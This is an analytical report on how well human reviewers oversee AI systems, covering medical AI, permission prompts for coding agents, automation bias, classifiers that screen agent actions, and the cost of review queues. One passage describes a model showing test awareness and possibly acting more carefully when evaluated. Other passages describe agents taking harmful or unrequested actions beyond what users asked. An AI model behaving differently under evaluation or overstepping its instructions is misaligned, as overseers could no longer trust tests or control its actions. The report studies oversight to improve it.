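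Much of medicine relies on the same kind of evidence. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Trials and experience showed that these drugs helped, and that was reason enough to use them. *The Allure of Simplicity* uses the term "consistency argument" for the case that people should judge medical AI by the same standards of evidence as other medical treatments. It cites Alex John London's 2019 work as one source of the view that accuracy matters more than explanation.

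The argument is even stronger where a plausible explanation has done harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because a theory of how cancer recurs seemed to require it, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. If doctors choose a system they understand over a more accurate one they don't, more patients may die without any compensating benefit.

One reply is that an accurate output does not help a patient unless the doctor uses it well. Doctors may ignore a correct warning because they cannot see the reason for it, or misunderstand what the system has predicted. One neural network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The prediction was correct, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. But a doctor who used it to decide who could safely go home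 would have discharged some of the patients who most needed treatment.

Defenders of accuracy can rightly answer that the hospital should have tested the system for the decision it was going to make. But somebody has to notice that the two questions differ, and a readable model makes that easier. Even an imperfect explanation may be useful. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* accepts that explanations produced after the fact only approximate a system's reasoning, but argues that they can make doctors and AI more accurate together. Accuracy should therefore take priority over explanation where researchers have tested the whole arrangement, including what doctors do with the output, but not where they have tested only the system.

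### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a system has handled many cases without a single failure. If it fails with probability *p* in each case, and the cases are independent of one another, the chance that it gets through *n* cases without failing is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

To find the highest error rate that is still plausible after such a record, set this chance at 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

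*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a check finds no errors, then with 95% confidence the error rate is no higher than about 3 divided by the number of cases checked. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to the group of agents that takes 10,000 actions a day.

| Independent cases without a failure | Error rate could still be about | Failures at 10,000 actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100 a day |
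| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 a day |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 a day |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 every 100 days |

After 3,000 clean cases, a developer still cannot comfortably rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000, because a system that fails that often has about a one-in-twenty chance of producing that record. To be 99% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, the developer would need about 4,600 clean cases.

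The result is only an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. Other evidence, such as tests of the system's parts, may give good reason to think it is, but the record alone cannot establish that.

The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed a failure. If developers discover only half of all wrong deletions, 3,000 apparently clean cases are consistent with a failure rate as high as one in 500. The rule doesn't account for how bad a failure would be, either. One failure in 1,000 is tolerable if it means restoring a file from a backup, but not if it means losing a customer database.

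### When past success is a poor guide

A track record applies only to cases like those that produced it. Durán and Formanek make the same qualification, saying that a reliable process will very likely be reliable in a similar situation, all else being equal. An agent's record of deleting 3,000 folders of test data on developers' own computers is little evidence of how it would behave on a company's live servers. A new version of the model also needs new evidence, since GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra behaved very differently in the same tests. This weakens the comparison with aspirin, because aspirin's molecule stays the same after the trials.

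The cases may also be less independent than they look. Suppose the 3,000 deletions took place in 30 projects, and the agent gets either every deletion in a project right or every one wrong, depending on whether it interprets the project's layout correctly. The developer then has only 30 independent cases, and the upper limit on the share of projects where the agent fails is about one in ten. In most real records, the cases are partly independent.

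Copies of one model share its mistakes too. If 100 copies agree that a folder is safe to delete, their agreement is little more evidence than one copy's answer. Durán and Formanek say that robustness analysis needs models that differ substantially in structure, not one model with different settings. Their example is two simulations of an epidemic, one that represented individual Italians and one that modelled travel between areas of population. A result that both produce is less likely to come from a quirk in either one. Shared mistakes also do more damage, because a fault in a widely used model can affect patients in every hospital that uses it, while a doctor's misjudgement affects only that doctor's patients.

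More testing does not help if the system behaves differently when it is being tested. The rule of three assumes that the tested cases are a fair sample of future cases. Apollo Research found signs of test awareness in Astra, which puts that assumption in doubt. The system may have learned in training to take more care in situations that resemble tests, without hiding anything. Even then, a million clean tests would set no limit on its error rate in real use.

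A random sample of real work is better evidence, provided that the system cannot detect which cases people will examine. But a system that would misbehave only when the stakes were unusually high could still have a long record of everyday work with no misbehavior in it. Hardwig's exception for bad faith covers this possibility, and a user with specific grounds to suspect it should not treat a good record as sufficient reason to rely on the system.

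### Relying only when the system is confident

Under selective reliance, a system answers when its confidence is high and passes the remaining cases to a person. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule in the 1950s for machines that read printed characters. For example, if a wrong answer costs £1,000 and passing a case to a person costs £20, the system should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 20/1,000, or 2%.

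This assumes that the person always gets the answer right. If they are wrong in 1% of the cases they receive, each case they receive costs another £10 on average, and the threshold rises to 3%. The system's confidence must also be accurate. When it reports a 2% chance of error, it should be wrong about 2% of the time.

Chow's rule depends only on how confident the machine is. A later method, called learning to defer, also accounts for how well the person does. Developers train the system on examples of the person's decisions, so that it learns to pass the person the cases they are likely to handle better. Passing on a case that is equally hard for both achieves little.

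In *Fail Fast, or Ask*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) tried a version of selective reliance that needs no extra training. They gave three reasoning models 500 of the hardest questions from MATH, a set of mathematics problems. They treated a long chain of thought as a sign of doubt and passed the questions that produced the longest chains to an imaginary expert. The error rates below cover only the questions the models answered themselves.

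| Model | Answers every question | Passes on 7.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 2.8% wrong | About 1% wrong |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.8% wrong | About 4% wrong |
| OpenAI o3 | 3.8% wrong | No improvement |

Qwen3 got about 14 of the 500 questions wrong. Passing 38 of the 500 to the expert removed roughly nine of those errors, so about one in four of the answers the expert reviewed was wrong, compared with one in 36 overall. For the group of agents with 10,000 actions a day, passing on 7.5% would leave 750 to review. At a minute each, this would take 12.5 hours instead of 167, which two people could handle.

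The gain depends on the expert, and Zellinger and Thomson assumed one who answered every question instantly and perfectly. But the questions referred to the expert would be the ones a person is most likely to get wrong too. If the expert also got a quarter of them wrong, referring them would leave the total number of errors unchanged. Zellinger and Thomson therefore recommend choosing an expert for their accuracy on the difficult questions. They consider learning to defer impractical for large models that customers can reach only through a provider.

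Selective reliance also needs a usable sign of doubt. In o3, long reasoning did not predict errors well enough to help, and Zellinger and Thomson suggest this may be because of how OpenAI optimised the model. Reasoning length may be even less informative in a model such as Astra, which often writes almost no reasoning. Some errors also come with no sign of doubt. About five of Qwen3's wrong answers would have passed as confident, so nobody would have checked them.

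Waiting for a sign that the system is uncertain also takes time. The three models averaged between 68 and 126 seconds per question, which may be longer than the decision window. Zellinger and Thomson therefore added a faster model that received each question first and could answer it, pass it to the reasoning model, or send it straight to the expert. When the fast model handled 60% of the questions, the average wait fell by about 37% for Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1. Accuracy, averaged over different rates of passing questions on, fell from 99% to 93% for Qwen3 and from 96% to 91% for DeepSeek R1.

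### The rule that pilots follow the machine

Aviation has gone further than selective reliance. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system (TCAS) that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and estimates how soon they could collide. When about half a minute or less remains, it issues an instruction to climb or descend. If both aircraft have the system, the units coordinate so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The pilots still fly the aircraft, but they have no time to repeat the calculation.

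On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS, the automatic collision avoidance system on both aircraft, instructed the same crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, who did not know about the TCAS instructions and repeated his own. Both aircraft descended and collided near Überlingen about 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people on board.

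The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed the machine. Either source of instructions would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,000 feet below it. If the Tupolev had climbed, the aircraft would have moved apart even faster.

German investigators found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operating manual gave priority to the controller's instructions and described TCAS as an additional aid. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, later made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if it conflicts with the controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports a TCAS instruction, the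 controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path.

This is close to what Raz meant by an authority whose decision replaces other reasons, and several conditions justify it. The two crews must do opposite things, which they cannot ensure if each decides separately how much weight to give the machine. They also have no better source, since it is hard to judge another aircraft's height and course at night, and a controller's radar picture is several seconds old. A needless instruction usually leads only to a brief change of height. The exception for danger to the aircraft lets the crews act on other warnings, such as one that the ground is too close.

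Near-collisions between aircraft are too rare for anyone to have justified the rule by the rule of three. Engineers relied instead on the narrowness of the task and on a written decision procedure that they could run through very large numbers of simulated encounters. They also kept correcting the procedure. The Boeing's unit had continued to instruct its crew to descend while the Tupolev was descending too, and a later version of TCAS is better at reversing an instruction when the other aircraft does not comply.

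Almost none of these conditions hold for a developer who decides in advance to approve every deletion an agent proposes. The agent follows no written procedure, a wrong deletion may be permanent, and the developer, unlike the pilots, can delay the decision.

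## How often do people catch errors when they are asked to approve?

Developers can take as long as they like to answer a permission prompt, but the prompt prevents harm only if they refuse the harmful commands. The catch rate is the share of wrong or dangerous outputs that a reviewer stops. Measuring it requires knowing which outputs are wrong, so researchers usually plant the errors themselves.

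### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic published such a test in August 2026 to support its decision to make automatic mode the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study rather than on their own projects, and knew it was an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text of the prompt had changed.

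According to Anthropic's figures, the testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions (13.6%). The classifier that screens actions in automatic mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers did worst on the commands that the classifier missed. They refused 5% of those (6 of 116), compared with 15% of the ones it blocked. If every command had needed approval from both a tester and the classifier, the catch rate would have risen only from 89% to 89.6%.

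The testers' catch rate for dangerous commands also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Part of the drop may reflect differences between testers, since people who click through prompts quickly are more likely to reach their fiftieth.

The test was artificial, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands at work. The testers had nothing to lose, which may have made them careless, although knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. They also lacked what a developer knows about their own project, such as which other programs use a folder. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier stopped in this test, and a reviewer who refused every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic also sells the product whose new default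 it was defending. These problems probably don't explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in automatic mode. This agrees with the experiment, but the developers had chosen their own modes, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

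People did much better in an independent experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved each action separately stopped about 60% of those seven, and an automated reviewer stopped about 54%. A third group, who set rules in advance for matters such as spending money or deleting things, stopped only about 40%, mostly because they set the rules to "ask" and then approved what the agent proposed.

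The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly. Yan's participants judged everyday actions, answered at most 18 prompts and saw an unwanted action in more than a third of them. But the results show that how often people catch errors depends heavily on the conditions of the review.

### Ten dangerous actions in a day

Suppose a group of agents takes 10,000 actions in a day, and 10 of them are dangerous. If reviewers catch 13.6% of the dangerous actions, about 8.6 get through on average. At the 5% rate that Anthropic found late in a session, 9.5 get through. At the classifier's 89%, about 1.1 do.

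If reviewers' mistakes were unrelated, each dangerous action would get past *n* reviewers with probability 0.864ⁿ. Two reviewers would catch 25% of dangerous actions, ten would catch 77%, and it would take about 15 to match the classifier. At ten seconds per action, 15 people reading every action would need about 417 hours of work for each day of agent activity. Real reviewers tend to miss the same things, so they would need even longer.

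A high approval rate does not prove that people are inattentive. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of actions. Anthropic infers from its 97% approval rate that many users click through by reflex. The planted commands are much stronger evidence of this than the approval rate. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. The rise to 97% could mean that users have become less careful, agents have become more reliable, or both.

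### Why people question plans more than commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests to run a command. The 39% shows that these users are willing to say no, but like the 3%, it is not a catch rate, because users may reject a safe plan that they don't like.

A plan is easier to judge because it describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and the user already knows what they wanted. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that developers stepped in when an agent had misunderstood the task, chosen an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked. All of these problems can show up in a plan. Rejecting a plan can also save hours of work in the wrong direction.

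Reviewers often cannot tell from a command's text what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. *Shall We Approve?* describes a request to clear out old build files and recompile, for which the agent proposes the same command in two workspaces. The command is harmless in one and destructive in the other, so a reviewer who sees only its text has to investigate or guess.

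In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than those who did not. The survey relied on volunteers to report their own habits, so the exact share is uncertain, but the results suggest that warning developers about the risks will not by itself make them read approval prompts.

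### Fatigue, bias and rare errors

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person has to approve many actions, nearly all of them harmless. It grows with the number of prompts, and the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test is consistent with this. Outside the laboratory, many people avoid it by turning the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 user reports and found 80 in which automatic approval had contributed to the problem. Some of these users had accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

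Fatigue cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions. Researchers first described automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion, in aviation. It can affect even the first decision of the day.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the product credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Experience protected radiologists only partly, as accuracy among the most experienced still fell from 82% to 46%. The radiologists could see the mammograms themselves and usually rated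 them correctly without a misleading suggestion.

Rare errors cause a separate problem, even for a well-rested reviewer who does not especially trust the AI. Suppose a reviewer refuses 90% of dangerous actions and mistakenly refuses 5% of harmless ones. The table shows the results over 10,000 actions.

| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | Refused correctly | Refused needlessly | Share of refusals that were justified |
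|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 10 | 9 | About 500 | Under 2% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both cases, but in the second nearly every refusal wastes time. Reviewers naturally respond by refusing less often, so they miss more of the dangerous actions. They also get little practice. A developer who answers 100 prompts a day at that rate will see a dangerous one about every ten days and, with a catch rate of 13.6%, will recognise one about every 74 days.

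Bainbridge's operators had the same difficulty with displays on which very little happened. *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) warns against relying on doctors' watchfulness to keep medical AI safe. Improving a system can also lead reviewers to catch a smaller share of its errors, by making errors rarer. If a new version makes a tenth as many errors but reviewers catch half as large a share of them, the number that get through falls by less than 90%.

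Each problem needs a different remedy. Asking for fewer approvals reduces fatigue but does little about automation bias in the approvals that remain. It makes errors a larger share of the remaining prompts only if the removed prompts are mostly harmless.

### Doctors and an AI system that stopped working

In Anthropic's test, the testers faced one dangerous command. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether doctors would notice an AI system getting steadily worse, in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Forty-eight participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal, with advice from what they took to be an AI system. The researchers told them the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but set its advice to be right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of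 the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Half the doctors saw the advice before they answered. The others had to answer first and could revise their answer after seeing the advice. The researchers expected this second method, called cognitive forcing, to protect doctors from bad advice.

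Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where the advice was always wrong. There were only two possible answers, so every mistake in that block meant accepting the advice. Participants therefore caught 58% of the errors, when random guessing would have caught half. The group that saw the advice first caught 65%, and the group that answered before seeing it caught 52%. The latter group's initial answers were about equally accurate in all four blocks, so the recordings had not become harder and the advice was turning correct answers into wrong ones.

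Only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed a decline. On average, participants' confidence in themselves fell about as much as their trust in the system, and it fell sooner. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% may have led participants to question their own judgement instead of the system's.

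The participants also lowered accuracy when the system was working well. They scored 81% in the first block, where accepting all the advice would have scored 90%. In the later blocks, when the system was failing, they did better than the system but worse than people working without it. Whether oversight worked therefore depends on whether the doctors had to beat the system alone, which they did not do when it was working well, or at least match people working alone, which they did not do when it was failing.

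The experiment was small, and 18 of the participants were final-year medical students. They had no patient to examine, and the system failed faster and more completely than most real ones would. A subtler fault might harm each patient less, but it would probably be harder to notice.

### Wrong advice from a language model

Training in AI does not seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual sources. One group received unaltered recommendations, and the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

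Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. That is an average over all six cases, so if the errors did not affect scores in the three cases with sound advice, they lowered scores in the other three by about 28 points. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the group with unaltered advice and 76.1% in the group with errors.

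Zwaan and colleagues object that "automation bias" misnames the effect, and the trial's design partly supports them. No group worked without AI, so some of the doctors who received wrong advice might have missed the diagnosis anyway, and scored lower only because they lacked the help that the other group got. Nor did any group receive the same errors from a colleague or a textbook, so the trial cannot show that doctors defer to machines in particular. The harm to patients is the same whatever the effect is called, but the remedy may differ, because teaching doctors to distrust AI will not help those who could not have made the diagnosis by themselves. A later trial with 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to prompt doctors to match their scrutiny to the quality of the advice.

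Some evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment with notes by doctors who had not. A classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets, which suggests that the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot. But comparing all the notes cannot show what doctors do in the few cases where a chatbot is wrong.

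### When reviewers can read the AI's reasoning

A chain of thought can reveal a mistake that isn't visible in the output alone, but it can also make a bad recommendation more persuasive. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested this with 752 people who played hiring managers.

The participants studied ten past hiring decisions and then predicted whether new candidates should get the job. In the first 20 rounds, they and the AI had ratings for each candidate's education and experience. In the next 20, the participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which had the greatest influence on the correct answer. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating. In every round, the participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision. Some saw none of the AI's reasoning,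 some saw a brief version of it, and some saw a longer version.

| Reasoning shown | Final decisions that agreed with the AI, when participants had the extra rating | Gain in accuracy from the extra rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

The extra rating made all three groups more accurate, but those who saw reasoning made less use of the rating. The loss was only two or three points, and the task was artificial, with a fixed formula for the right answer and no feedback between rounds. Experts might also react differently. But the participants knew exactly what the AI lacked and had formed their own view before hearing from it, which are advantages a designer might try to provide. A developer who knows that a second project uses a folder is in a similar position, and a fluent account of why the folder is safe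 to delete could lead the developer to give that fact too little weight, though it is the key reason to object.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*. Text in the form of "first I consider this, then I revise that" makes a system seem able to deliberate, and AI's reputation for superior intelligence then makes its apparent deliberation seem worth deferring to. They argue that developers should stop having models give users reasons for their outputs. Their argument is conceptual, and the small effects Chen and colleagues found do not justify going that far. A chain of thought may mislead a user who is deciding whether to agree but still help a monitor who is looking for misbehaviour.

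Better displays have not yet solved the problem. In three user studies of an agent that operates a computer, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small errors with large effects when they read a record of the agent's steps. A new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

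People can miss errors even when they make an effort to check. The 36 people in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected their agents' work, but they never generated the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, even though their success at finding defects varied widely. An organisation that checks only whether its reviewers are busy or confident could easily conclude that such oversight was working.

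### Are people and AI better together?

By 2024 the evidence was already against the general rule that a person and a machine together do better than either alone, which many arrangements for human approval assume. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. A *g* of −0.5 means that the first group's average was half a standard deviation below the second's.

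On average, people and AI together did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Two tasks from one of the experiments show the contrast. The AI was right 73% of the time in both.

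| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine. If so, approval works worst where an organisation has most reason to use AI. The doctor in the earlier example, who overrules a more accurate system in half of their disagreements, fits this pattern.

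Later work has mostly confirmed the average. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023, so the problem might have been fading. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, later found much the same with generative AI. Across 420 papers, people working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, they did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35), though this figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results. AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction, with small human audits, so some errors may remain. Newer models do not seem to have been enough to make the combination work better.

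Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think the 2024 result is too pessimistic. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, they reanalysed the same studies and found that only 10 of the 74 papers had any condition in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. Without that feedback, people cannot learn when the AI is likely to be wrong. When participants received explanations from the AI but no feedback, the human–AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When they received both explanations and feedback, the combination tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), although the estimate is uncertain. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the difference may have other causes.

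### When reviewers do add value

Reviewers are most useful when they have relevant information that the machine lacks. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the extra rating improved accuracy by at least 15 points even in the group that used it least. A developer who knows what else depends on a folder can help in the same way, but someone given the same text as the classifier and less time to read it probably cannot.

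Reviewers also need to learn how their decisions turned out. A radiologist may get a biopsy result weeks later, but a developer who refuses a command rarely finds out whether it would have done harm. Feedback is easiest to provide where outcomes are quick and clear. Berger and colleagues note that late or noisy feedback can hinder learning.

It may also help to give the person and the machine different parts of the job. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations with some division of labour did better than those without, though this too is a correlation. For example, the user could review the agent's plan while a classifier screens the individual commands. The user would then judge whether the agent has understood what they want, which the classifier could only infer from what they have written.

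Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a commentary that sets four conditions for human judgement to protect patients: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and the practical ability to intervene. Formal authority is not enough if using it burdens the doctor. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who thinks a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst when an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the flag may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Overriding it means writing extra documentation, reassuring the patient, and possibly facing liability if the tool was right, so the doctor has a reason to agree with the tool whether or not it is correct.

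A developer who gets a routine permission prompt has the authority and the means to refuse, but often too little information to decide well. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. In that setting, there could be few enough prompts to investigate, and the reviewer could be someone who knows the system. Anthropic's test did not measure how many dangerous commands such a reviewer would catch.

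## What does slowing a decision down gain, and what does it cost?

Slowing down is meant to give more decisions the attention reviewers can give when they have only a few to make. The table applies five ways of slowing down to an agent's plan to delete folders of old test data.

| Method | Example | Reason for failed checking that it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Holding an action until someone approves it | The folder stays until the developer answers | Too little time |
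| Limiting the rate of actions | The agent may propose 20 deletions an hour | Too many decisions |
| Acting in reversible stages | The agent moves the folder to a recycle bin, which empties after 30 days | Too little time, and sometimes hidden reasoning |
| Halting at a threshold | The agent stops once it has deleted ten folders in a minute | Too little time to notice that many actions are going wrong |
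| Making the reviewer think first | The developer notes what uses the folder before seeing the agent's advice | None of the four, but it may reduce automation bias |

None of these methods gives reviewers expertise they lack, though a hold may give them time to find someone who has it.

### Holds, stages and thresholds

A hold needs a rule for what happens if nobody answers. In *Right to History* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, silence counts as a refusal once the time limit passes. Refusing by default suits the folder, which does no harm by staying where it is, but is less suitable for an urgent security fix, because an attacker may use the delay.

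The situation can also change during the hold. If another program saves new files in the folder while the developer is at lunch, the approval covers files the developer never considered. *Right to History* therefore has the system check the agent's permissions again after approval. In *Faramesh* (2026), a similar design, a person's approval triggers a new evaluation of the action rather than releasing it directly.

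Staging can give people more time to decide without delaying the work. A recycle bin, for example, gives the developer 30 days to reverse a deletion. If another project stops working in that time, the developer can restore the folder without knowing why the agent chose it. The developer can check the effect of the deletion instead of the agent's reasoning. But a program that reads the folder once a quarter may not fail until after the 30 days, and nobody can take back a password once an agent has sent it to a stranger.

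Thresholds are easy to apply because nobody has to understand any single action. A sample specification in *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) limits a group of agents to a total cost of one dollar and a running time of 180 seconds, and one agent in the group to 25 tool uses. Such limits contain an agent that is stuck in a loop or repeating a mistake, but they don't stop a single command that deletes a customer database, because it costs almost nothing and takes less than a second.

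### What a reviewer can do with extra time

In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) use a simple formula for the value of review. If a reviewer spends time *r* on an AI output, the chance that it still contains an undetected error is

*p*(*r*) = *p*∞ + (*p*₀ − *p*∞) × e^(−*κr*).

Here *p*₀ is the chance of an error without review, *p*∞ is the part that no amount of review would remove, and *κ* is the reviewer's skill at checking. Suppose *p*₀ is 20%, *p*∞ is 5%, and each minute of review halves the gap between the current chance and 5%. The first minute lowers the chance of an undetected error from 20% to 12.5%, but the fifth lowers it only from 5.9% to 5.5%.

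If a reviewer cannot understand the material at all, *κ* is zero and the chance stays at 20% however long the review lasts. If reviewers are not shown the evidence that would expose an error, *p*∞ is high, and even a skilled reviewer soon stops making progress. Bartolucci and Vivo assume this formula rather than measure it, but it shows why an organisation should check what its reviewers can do in five minutes before giving them an hour.

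### How long the queue gets

Holding actions for review also creates a queue, and waiting in it can delay decisions far more than the review itself. The standard model has one reviewer, cases that arrive at random, and review times that vary widely around their average. Let *λ* be the number of cases that arrive per hour and *μ* the number the reviewer can handle per hour.

A new case finds on average *L* cases ahead of it. Each of those takes 1/*μ* hours on average, and so does the new case, so its average time from arrival to verdict is

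*W* = (*L* + 1)/*μ*.

In the long run, the average number of cases present equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each case stays, so *L* = *λW*. Putting this into the first equation gives

*W* = 1/(*μ* − *λ*).

A reviewer who needs two minutes per case on average can handle 30 an hour.

| Cases arriving per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time from arrival to verdict | Average number of cases waiting or under review |
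|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes | 1 |
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes | 4 |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes | 9 |
| 29 | 97% | 1 hour | 29 |
| 29.5 | 98% | 2 hours | 59 |

When the workload rises by about a fifth, from 24 to 29 cases an hour, the average delay becomes six times as long. At 30 an hour or more, the queue keeps growing. At 24 cases an hour, the reviewer is idle for a fifth of the day, and this idle time keeps the average delay down to ten minutes, though a manager might regard it as a waste of money.

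The average delay also doesn't show how long the slowest cases take. In the same model, if a decision is useful only within 15 minutes, about 22% of cases miss the deadline at 24 arrivals an hour, and about 78% miss it at 29.

Real review times may vary more than the model assumes, because most cases are routine and a few are very long. Bartolucci and Vivo use a more general formula, in which the average wait before a review starts is

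*ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *c*²)/2 × *s*.

Here *ρ* is the share of time the reviewer is busy, *s* is the average time per case, and *c*² measures how much those times vary. Suppose three cases arrive each hour and people working without AI need exactly ten minutes for each. The average wait is five minutes. If an AI system drafts the answers, suppose a review takes four minutes, but one case in 20 contains an error that gets through and takes another 80 minutes to repair. The average time per case falls from ten minutes to eight, but the average wait rises from five minutes to about 15 because other cases pile up behind the long repairs. A company that measured only the time per case would see the two minutes saved and miss the longer wait.

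Congestion can also make the review worse. Bartolucci and Vivo show that when other cases are waiting, a reviewer who wants to minimise total delay should let more low-risk outputs through unchecked and spend less time on the rest. A hold therefore gives little protection unless the organisation also adds reviewers or reduces the number of cases.

### Setting a limit on the rate

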